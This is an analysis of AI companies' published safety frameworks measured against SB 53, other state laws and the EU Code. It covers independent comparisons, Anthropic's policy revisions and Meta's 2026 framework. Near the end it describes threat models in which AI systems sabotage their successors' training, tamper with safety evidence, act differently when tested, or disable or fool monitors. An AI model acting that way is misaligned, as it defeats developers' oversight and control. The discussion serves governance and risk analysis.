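If a company is liable for breaking its voluntary promises, its lawyers have a reason to recommend fewer and vaguer ones. Outsiders can check a specific commitment, such as OpenAI's promise of misalignment protections before large-scale internal use, and accuse the company of breaking it. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

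A developer can also write exceptions into its framework. OpenAI has a clause on lowering safeguards after a competitor's release. If it included that clause in a framework under SB 53, it could lower its safeguards as the clause allows and still comply with the law.

SB 53 requires a framework to address ten topics, so California could reply that a company can't avoid a penalty by publishing a document that skips them. The framework's thresholds must also relate to catastrophic risk, which the law defines by naming weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, and loss of control. California could argue that a framework with nothing on one of these isn't a "compliant document", and that leaving out a known danger makes the rest of the document misleading.

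That reply only partly succeeds. Under the legislative committee's reading of SB 53, a company could comply by openly stating that it has no threshold for extortion by an unsupervised agent. New York's law requires detail, which makes such a bare statement riskier there, but neither law sets a minimum level of safety.

Other parts of the law still apply to a company with a minimal framework. In California, employees responsible for managing these risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities even if the company has broken no promise, and the company may not retaliate. The duty to report critical safety incidents doesn't depend on the framework either. A state can also use general law against conduct it considers dangerous, as in the lawsuit against OpenAI.

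The lawsuit also supports the other side. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. A company that had promised less would be less exposed to those two accusations, although the public nuisance claim would remain.

SB 53 probably rewards high or vague thresholds, though only modestly, because the penalties are small. It offers less protection to a company that leaves out a listed risk altogether, because that company has to defend a visible gap. Companies have a clearer incentive to leave manipulation out of their frameworks. Including it gains them nothing under the state laws, and if a court treats the whole document as the framework, it creates a promise that the state can enforce.

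### Federal pre-emption

Congress could make these arguments irrelevant by passing a law that overrides, or pre-empts, the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

In November 2025, Bonta joined a group of 36 attorneys general who opposed a pre-emption provision proposed for the annual defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. The law firm Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists it among bills that could replace the state requirements or add to them.

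Following a federal law could also satisfy some state requirements, even if that law doesn't pre-empt them. California and New York may accept reports under an equivalent federal system in place of their own incident reports. The Illinois Senate's text lets a developer satisfy the whole act by following a federal law that the state has designated, but only if that law requires independent audits.

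The New York and Illinois acts will take effect as scheduled unless Congress enacts a bill that suspends them or a court finds that existing federal law already overrides them.

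## Independent comparisons as the mandates began, late 2025

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, five months after the EU's duties began to apply. In the weeks before SB 53 took effect, METR, the Future of Life Institute, and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, compared the safety frameworks that companies had published. They found that the frameworks covered biological weapons and cyberattacks fairly well, but manipulation and loss of control poorly. They disagreed on several details, mostly because each organisation had its own standard for what counts as covering a risk.

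### METR's list of threats

METR published the new edition of its comparison on December 9, 2025. It quoted twelve companies' policies side by side and listed the threats each covers, without grading the policies. On METR's list, eleven companies cover biological weapons and ten cover cyber offence. Six cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and six cover automated AI R&D. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA cover manipulation. NVIDIA and Cohere, a smaller developer, cover illegal discrimination, which the EU Code's drafters had dropped from its compulsory risks.

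METR also counted how many policies contain each of nine common elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only eight state conditions for halting a model's development. Of the seven developers, METR leaves only Amazon and xAI out of those eight, although both state conditions for halting a release.

The list of threats shows fairly reliably which domains a company mentions, but not how much the company promised to do about them. For example, it lists cyber operations for Anthropic, which had no threshold for them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), from November, gives a similar overall picture, with most frameworks concentrating on CBRN, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour.

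### The Future of Life Institute's comparison with the Code

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies about twice a year in its AI Safety Index and released the winter edition on December 2, 2025. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that a panel of independent experts judged eight companies. To inform the grades for safety frameworks, the institute compared descriptions of the companies' frameworks with the relevant measures of the EU Code. It found no published framework for three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The other five were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so the comparison does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

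The Future of Life Institute looked at how each company had chosen which risks to cover. OpenAI and Meta had published criteria, and Anthropic said it had consulted experts and forecasters and commissioned research. Google DeepMind attributed its choice to "early research", but neither it nor xAI described a formal process.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI described their thresholds mainly in words and did not clearly map them to particular tests. This could be a problem even in domains that everyone agrees they cover, because the Code requires measurable tiers. A threshold such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice is hard to measure unless the company also specifies which test results would meet it.

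xAI had numbers, but not of the kind the Code asks for. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Both figures measure how a model behaves. A model could know a great deal about making weapons and stay within the first limit by refusing to answer, whereas the Code requires tiers based on capabilities. The institute also noted that xAI had not tied either number to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards.

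The Future of Life Institute's newer edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from July, graded safety frameworks B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI. Seven reviewers set the grades using public information and the companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and xAI did not answer the survey. Mistral, a French developer that came last overall, objected that the index didn't suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for others to download and modify.

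According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the July edition's main finding was that key commitments had weakened while models became more powerful. Meta's overall grade nevertheless rose from D to D+ between the two editions, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F.

### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies that METR compared. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

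Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% meant that its framework did not mention the subject, 25% that it partly addressed the criterion with limited information, 50% that it did so moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

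In risk identification, for example, known risks count for 40% of the score, the search for unknown risks for 20%, and modelling how harm could happen for 40%. OpenAI scored 63% for known risks, 0% for the search for unknown ones and 18% for modelling, giving it a weighted score of 32% for the whole area.

The choice and justification of risk domains make up only a tenth of a company's total score. Amazon had no manipulation domain and scored 25% for covering known risks, but full marks on that criterion would have added less than four points to its total. Total scores mostly measure how well a company manages the risks it has chosen, so they are a weak indicator of missing domains.

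The table shows the overall scores from the study's March 2026 revision and some of the scores most directly relevant to gaps. The scores are for the developers' 2025 frameworks. Anthropic's was version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026.

| Developer | Overall | Covering known risks | Justifying exclusions | Finding unknown risks | Setting a risk tolerance | Loss-of-control safeguards |
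|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 16% | 30% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The median score for all twelve companies was 18%. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational, because they borrowed its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. But they calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so the field's immaturity explains only part of the shortfall.

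No company scored above 10% for finding unknown risks. A high score required a dedicated process before release, such as open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep looking for new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues point out that this commitment is now gone. The omission also matters under the Code, which requires signatories to search for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies.

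A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Ideally it combines a probability with a severity, for example less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company had set one this way, and none scored above 22% for setting a tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm in numbers but didn't say what probability of it would be unacceptable. xAI set a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no tolerance for loss of control. Meta did best because it named specific outcomes it wanted to prevent.

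Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Companies were scored on how they would establish that a model with dangerous abilities would not cause harm by itself. Anthropic promised to make such a case but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind said it was still researching approaches to the most serious level. xAI scored zero, even though loss of control was one of the two broad risks in its framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that the vagueness may reflect reasonable uncertainty about what works, but outsiders could not tell from these frameworks how well prepared the companies were.

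Companies also scored poorly on explaining why they had excluded certain risks. OpenAI and Meta had both published criteria for including a risk, but OpenAI scored 50% and Meta 10%. Cohere, a smaller developer, also scored 10%, although it had argued that it excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because research on their likelihood was methodologically immature.

### The gaps on January 1, 2026

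None of the three comparisons shows all the gaps between the seven frameworks and the law, because none separates radiological and nuclear weapons from the rest of CBRN for every developer and also checks for thresholds. The table combines their evidence with the text of the frameworks. It uses the versions that METR compared and leaves out the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. The entries mean:

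- **Threshold:** the framework sets a threshold for the risk, so there is no gap in coverage.
- **Exploratory:** the framework has a threshold that the developer calls exploratory.
- **Narrower:** the framework covers only part of what the law describes.
- **Named only:** the framework mentions the risk without setting a threshold for it.
- **Missing:** the framework does not include the risk among those it manages.
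- **Reverse:** the framework sets a threshold for a risk that the law does not name as a separate domain.

| Developer | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Automated AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold | Threshold | Named only | Narrower | Missing, with a reason | Reverse |
| OpenAI | Threshold | Named only | Threshold | Named only | Missing | Reverse |
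| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Exploratory | Exploratory | Reverse |
| Meta | Threshold | Missing | Threshold | Missing | Missing | Named only, no legal gap |
| xAI | Threshold, on refusals | Named only | Named only | Narrower | Missing | Not covered, no legal gap |
| Microsoft | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Narrower | Missing | Reverse |
| Amazon | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Missing | Missing | Reverse |

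None of the seven developers had a settled threshold for harmful manipulation, or a loss-of-control threshold that matched the Code's full definition. Google DeepMind came closest, with at least an exploratory threshold for both, and was the only developer with some kind of threshold for every risk domain compared. It added manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, on September 22, 2025.

Some judgements in the table are debatable. "Narrower" covers quite different approaches to loss of control. Anthropic tied its main requirement to skill at AI research, Microsoft measured how long a model could work unaided, and xAI measured dishonesty. Someone who thinks dishonesty is the best early sign of a model escaping control might rate xAI higher. A "Threshold" entry also doesn't show whether the threshold is low enough or measurable enough to satisfy the Code.

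The gaps differ in legal weight. Amazon's and Meta's gaps on loss of control mattered most, because both the Code and SB 53 cover that risk. Six companies had no manipulation threshold, which SB 53 does not require, but all of them except Meta had signed the Code's safety chapter, which covers manipulation.

As in March 2025, five of the seven developers had thresholds for automated AI R&D, although neither the Code nor SB 53 names it as a separate risk. The likely explanation is that companies build their frameworks around capabilities they can test, including those that could lead to other dangers, while the laws list harms or dangerous events. A model does not cause harm just by doing research well. For a signatory of the Code, an AI R&D threshold can still form part of the work the Code requires on loss of control.

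### Where the comparisons disagree

The three organisations counted coverage differently. METR lists cyber operations among Anthropic's covered threats, while the Future of Life Institute describes them as an emerging category under evaluation. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second indicates that Anthropic had not set a threshold for them.

Loss of control is harder to compare because METR and Stelling and colleagues classify automated AI R&D differently. METR lists it separately from deceptive alignment and autonomous replication, while Stelling and colleagues treat it as an example of loss of control. Amazon's AI R&D threshold therefore counts as partial coverage of loss of control under Stelling and colleagues' approach, but only as coverage of AI R&D under METR's. The table above follows METR because the legal definitions centre on people losing control of a model, not on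 its skill at research.

Stelling and colleagues probably also gave OpenAI too much credit for covering known risks. They gave it 75%, the same as Google DeepMind, partly because it broke autonomy down into "tracked subcategories" such as replication and undermining safeguards. But OpenAI classed these as Research Categories, not Tracked Categories. OpenAI also had no manipulation domain, whereas Google DeepMind had one, so the equal scores seem a poor measure of coverage.

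The comparisons also differed on the search for unknown risks. The Future of Life Institute described Meta's expert workshops for identifying new catastrophic outcomes and Google DeepMind's promise to keep assessing whether other domains could cause severe harm. Stelling and colleagues gave both companies zero for finding unknown risks. They credited Meta's workshops under a separate criterion about finding risks after release, so Meta's zero doesn't mean it had no process.

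They also wrote that no company specified a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a refusal rate above 99%. xAI's limit on answering restricted questions looks like such a standard, although it is less demanding at 95%. The two organisations also disagree about Meta. The Future of Life Institute found no safeguard standards matched to Meta's thresholds, while Stelling and colleagues gave the company 75% for describing security at different capability levels.

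Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. Meta had described its threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind relied more on words such as "may". A one-point difference is too small to mean much, particularly as the totals in the study's appendix differ from the main results by up to a point.

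Part of the disagreement about Google DeepMind comes from the use of different versions of its framework. In its comparison of governance, the Future of Life Institute cited the safety councils named in version 2.0. Stelling and colleagues scored version 3.0, in which Google DeepMind had replaced those names with an unspecified "appropriate governance function".

The institute's headings also match those of Stelling and colleagues almost word for word. The two comparisons probably share a source, which would make them less independent than they look. SaferAI had a more direct conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati developer that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

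### What a published framework can show

A framework is good evidence of what a company has promised, and outsiders can compare versions to see when a promise changes. Stelling and colleagues found that when Google DeepMind added manipulation as a risk domain in version 3.0 of its framework, it also made some other thresholds less precise. The AI R&D threshold had previously given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". Anyone comparing only the lists of domains would see a clear improvement, because the lists show the added domain but not the lost detail.

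A published framework is weak evidence of what a company does. A company may take precautions that it doesn't describe, perhaps because detailed promises create legal liability. Stelling and colleagues warn that such a company could score below one with worse practices and better documents. A company may also write an ambitious framework and not follow it. xAI had committed to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which is a report on a model's testing and safety. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version it published in August.

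These comparisons also can't show whether a threshold is in the right place. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework described the necessary processes, not whether those processes were any good. A company could earn credit for a threshold set so high that a dangerous model would never reach it before release.

Independent audits could resolve some of these questions, but few companies had committed to them. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could show whether Anthropic had run the tests it promised, but not whether they were the right tests.

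## Anthropic's separate compliance framework, from December 2025

Anthropic published a second safety framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The new framework is meant to satisfy legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains Anthropic's voluntary policy.

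By July 2026, Anthropic described the compliance framework as covering all four risks the EU Code specifies. The voluntary policy had no thresholds for cyber offence or manipulation, and in February 2026 Anthropic had also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from it.

### What the compliance framework covers

In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework describes how the company assesses and mitigates cyber offence, CBRN threats, and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control". The framework sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in these domains and explains Anthropic's approach to safeguards, the security of model weights, and the response to safety incidents. Anthropic said much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years.

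This list filled two gaps in the Responsible Scaling Policy of the time, at least on paper. That policy set no threshold for cyber operations, and its main requirement on misaligned models depended on how good a model was at AI research. The compliance framework treats cyber offence and loss of control as separate domains. But the announcement doesn't give the level of ability that puts a model in each tier or the safeguards each tier requires, so readers can't tell from it whether the tiers are measurable enough for the Code.

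The announcement doesn't include a domain for the other crimes SB 53 lists, such as theft and extortion by an unsupervised model. Anthropic may cover them under cyber offence or loss of control.

### When manipulation appeared

The December announcement does not mention harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, includes it in a description of the same framework last updated on July 23, 2026. There are two plausible explanations:

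- Anthropic added manipulation to the framework between those dates, perhaps to prepare for August 2, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.
- The framework covered manipulation from the start, and Anthropic left it out of an announcement that was mainly about SB 53, which doesn't require it.

The July description repeats the December sentence almost exactly, but adds "and harmful manipulation" at the end. This is slight evidence that Anthropic added harmful manipulation to the framework, though the company may have changed only the description.

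The date matters because Anthropic had already signed the Code, which commits it to assessing manipulation risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic among the signatories as of December 2025. If Anthropic added manipulation shortly before the July update, its published frameworks lacked a domain the Code requires for almost a year after the EU duties began.

According to the Transparency Hub, the framework has a tiered system for "these risk categories", which now include manipulation. If the system does have tiers for manipulation, Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, whose compliance framework discusses manipulation but sets no tiers for it. However, the Hub does not describe a manipulation tier, and METR had difficulty writing one, so Anthropic's may not be measurable.

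Anthropic also restricts manipulation through its usage policy. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that a revised version, effective November 12, 2026, combines several existing rules into a section on deceptive campaigns. The section covers political and commercial deception, including hiding who is behind a message, amplifying content through fake accounts, and building tools for influence operations. The policy binds Anthropic's customers, not Anthropic.

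### The Responsible Scaling Policy after February 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic's Transparency Hub listed CBRN weapons and autonomous AI R&D as the two domains with thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced them with four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI system could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
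|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response |
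| High-stakes sabotage | Plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Publish the system's capabilities and tendencies, Anthropic's monitoring practices and the overall risk |
| Automated R&D | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as AI, energy, robotics and weapons | Log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, and get an outside review of its published risk assessment |

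The sabotage threshold improves Anthropic's coverage of loss of control because it does not depend on skill at AI research, as the previous requirement on misaligned models did. It depends on how much people rely on a system, what the system can access, and whether it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. In the near term, Anthropic is most worried about systems used inside AI companies, which might tamper with their successors' training or with the evidence about their own safety.

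Anthropic had already found it hard to rely on research ability as the trigger. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI R&D thresholds, full automation of entry-level research work. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5.

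The Code's definition of loss of control is still broader, because it sets no minimum level of harm. If people could no longer reliably shut down a model running one company's accounts, that would fit the Code's definition, but it would probably not cross Anthropic's threshold unless the model's actions could also make a global catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic's automated R&D threshold covers several fields, but for now the company tests only AI research. It considers this easier to assess and closer to what AI systems already do well. Version 3.0 placed the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers found this ambiguous, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it with two conditions, either of which is enough:

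- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI capabilities overall are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

In Anthropic's example of the second condition, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Fitting two years of such progress into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not have this effect, because doubling one input to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

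Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Two weeks later, the Transparency Hub still described the thresholds as covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated R&D.

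### What a threshold commits Anthropic to

The February rewrite also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

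In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers' security roughly meet "SL4", a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. For its own models at that threshold, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

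Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without such safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, although any company could use it to justify weaker promises. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

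In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, and so gives its exact wording less weight than he normally would. If he is right, even a domain with a threshold in the voluntary policy is less protected than it would have been in 2025.

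### The two documents domain by domain

The table compares Anthropic's public descriptions of the compliance framework with the thresholds in the voluntary policy since February 2026.

| Risk domain | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Where the law names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Two thresholds | The Code and the state laws |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | No threshold | The Code and the state laws |
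| Cyber offence | Covered | No threshold | The Code, and the state laws for unsupervised attacks |
| Loss of control | Covered, with sabotage | Sabotage threshold, narrower than the Code | The Code and the state laws |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered, by July 2026 | No threshold | The Code |
| Automated R&D | Not listed separately | Threshold | Neither, as a separate risk |

Anthropic gives a general reason for these differences in the introduction to version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. It wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it will address legal requirements that "exceed or differ" in separate documents. In a footnote, it defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it is not using the term in any statutory sense.

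This works well for radiological weapons, because a device that contaminated a city centre could exceed SB 53's $1 billion figure without destabilising the world. It is less convincing for nuclear weapons, which clearly could destabilise the world. Anthropic may think, as OpenAI does, that the scarcity of fissile material limits what an AI model can add, but it does not make that argument in the introduction. The automated R&D threshold mentions weapons development, so it might eventually apply to a model that accelerated nuclear research, but Anthropic isn't yet testing for that.

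Cyber offence is the most surprising domain to lack a threshold in the voluntary policy, because Anthropic took elaborate precautions against it in 2026. According to the Transparency Hub, the company gave partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work through Project Glasswing, then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also restricts the use of its models to search for software vulnerabilities, although security professionals can apply for an exemption on some models.

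The scale of harm alone does not easily explain why manipulation is omitted. Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophe excluded dangers in which AI played only an indirect role in broader social processes, but the 2026 definition seems wide enough to include manipulation that destabilised several governments. In 2025, Anthropic gave another reason, saying that persuasion was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, it says that its usage policy and its research on social effects address concerns the safety policy does not cover.

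Version 3.0 does treat manipulation as a sign of misalignment. A developer could argue that its models won't commit sabotage partly by showing that they don't tend to deceive or manipulate users. But a model without that tendency could still be very good at writing propaganda for someone who asked for it.

### Anthropic's proposal for legislation, June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic again chose its own list of risks, this time in a proposal for legislation aimed mainly at the US federal government. Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated R&D that could accelerate or amplify the other three. It chose them because it considered the harm severe and hard to reverse, and thought frontier AI could plausibly enable it in the near term.

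Anthropic's December 2025 summary of its previous proposal for federal legislation listed all CBRN harms and harms from misaligned autonomous models. The new list adds cyber operations and automated R&D but omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither list includes manipulation.

The definition of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's proposal follows SB 53, so it would still cover the weapons missing from the list. But the duties to test models and publish the results apply to the four named risks. Anthropic expects that lawmakers may need to adjust the list over time.

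For those four risks, the proposal is stricter than SB 53. A developer would have to:

- test its models for each risk and publish a summary of the results;
- explain in its safety framework how it evaluates each one and what safeguards it applies;
- publish a risk report at least every six months;
- regularly have a qualified, independent evaluator assess the risks.

A company could not satisfy these duties by stating that it had no approach to cyberattacks, as it perhaps could under SB 53. Anthropic also suggests ways for a government agency to block or deter dangerous models, including fines, bans on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It offers these as options because it thinks there is much room for debate about them.

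Anthropic is asking lawmakers to require cyber risk assessments, although its voluntary policy sets no cyber threshold. Its proposal would also make automated R&D a separate risk domain in law.

The proposal is also good evidence of how Anthropic ranks manipulation. Anthropic left manipulation out of both lists it drew up for itself in 2026, in its voluntary policy and in this proposal. Of its three documents, only the one it wrote to comply with the law covers manipulation. Anthropic does not say which of its three criteria manipulation fails. The most likely is the requirement that the harm be hard to reverse, which was also a plausible reason for OpenAI's decision in 2025.

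### Whether the split strengthens or weakens the voluntary policy

Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Responsible Scaling Policy would reflect its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. There is a good argument for keeping the policy separate from the compliance framework, because penalties for broken promises encourage cautious drafting. Separation lets Anthropic set ambitious goals and revise them often. It issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

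The voluntary policy goes further than the law in some respects. It has a threshold for automated R&D and requires risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic shares these reports with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and they are open to independent review, which has no equivalent in SB 53.

The less favourable reading is that Anthropic can satisfy regulators with one document while making its decisions under another. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy is described as establishing how Anthropic makes decisions about developing and deploying AI. Employees can report violations of that policy through an anonymous channel, but the Transparency Hub describes no such channel specifically for the compliance framework. Anthropic could therefore assess the risks from nuclear weapons, cyber offence and manipulation well enough to meet the law, while those assessments have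 little influence on whether it releases a model.

Project Glasswing is some evidence against this reading, because it shows that Anthropic's release decisions don't depend only on the voluntary policy's thresholds. SB 53 also requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework. When the company removed nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy, it still had a commitment on them that California could enforce, which it did not have before 2026.

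ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. To detect violations, the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Anthropic's compliance framework is therefore not subject to routine outside checks. Its voluntary policy provides for outside checks, but doesn't have the same legal force in California as the framework.

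An earlier dispute shows why it matters whether a safety commitment is legally binding. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although its current policy did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the 2023 promise also included tests for warning signs. The company's main version history did not highlight the change, which readers could find only in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

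If Anthropic made a material change like that to its compliance framework, SB 53 would require it to publish and justify the change. In December 2025, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". It made the February 2026 changes to its voluntary policy openly and gave reasons, but no law required it to keep the old commitments.

The less favourable reading has more support on coverage. The voluntary policy goes beyond the legal lists in one domain, automated R&D, and falls short of the Code in several. How much this matters depends on the tiers in the compliance framework. If its manipulation tier can require Anthropic to restrict or withhold a model, leaving manipulation out of the voluntary policy does little harm. If the tier leads only to monitoring, neither document makes a release depend on how well a model can manipulate people.

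## Meta's addition of loss of control, April 2026

Anthropic covered its new legal duties in a second document, while Meta rewrote its existing framework. On April 8, 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with version 2, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control to the two existing domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, the same day.

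At the start of 2026, only two of the seven developers, Meta and Amazon, had frameworks without a loss-of-control domain. Version 2 of Meta's framework added one in April, closing much of the gap between the framework and the risk domains the law requires. However, it defers the scenario in which a model escapes and copies itself, sets no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, and omits manipulation.

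### The two outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant real-world impact, and have no feasible way of regaining that ability. The Code's definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent. If a model ignored its operators for a day before they regained control, that could fit the Code's definition but probably not Meta's.

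Meta still organises its framework around outcomes it wants to prevent and threat scenarios that could lead to them. It lists two outcomes for loss of control, each with two scenarios:

- Meta loses the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This could happen because AI development speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. It could also happen because models consistently behave differently in tests than in real use.
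- Meta loses the ability to monitor a model in operation. The model might disable or corrupt the monitoring system, or it might adapt its behaviour so that the monitor sees nothing wrong.

In the scenario about faster development, a model would only have to do an AI researcher's work reliably and without help. It wouldn't have to misbehave. The scenario therefore brings automated AI R&D into a domain with thresholds, whereas in 2025 Meta had treated it only as a capability that could enhance others.

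None of the four scenarios requires a criminal or a hostile state. Meta built its 2025 scenarios around threat actors, but Version 2 includes them only where they are relevant.

### Why Meta starts from failed controls

For weapons and cyberattacks, Meta begins with a final harm, such as mass casualties, but for loss of control it begins with the failure of the measures that control a model. Meta says it does this because it found in its threat modelling that many paths to catastrophe pass through the failure of the same few control mechanisms, and because it thinks nobody can reasonably foresee many of the final harms or when they would happen.

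This makes the domain much easier to test, because a developer can check whether a model is able to fool a monitor but can't simulate every disaster an uncontrolled model might cause.

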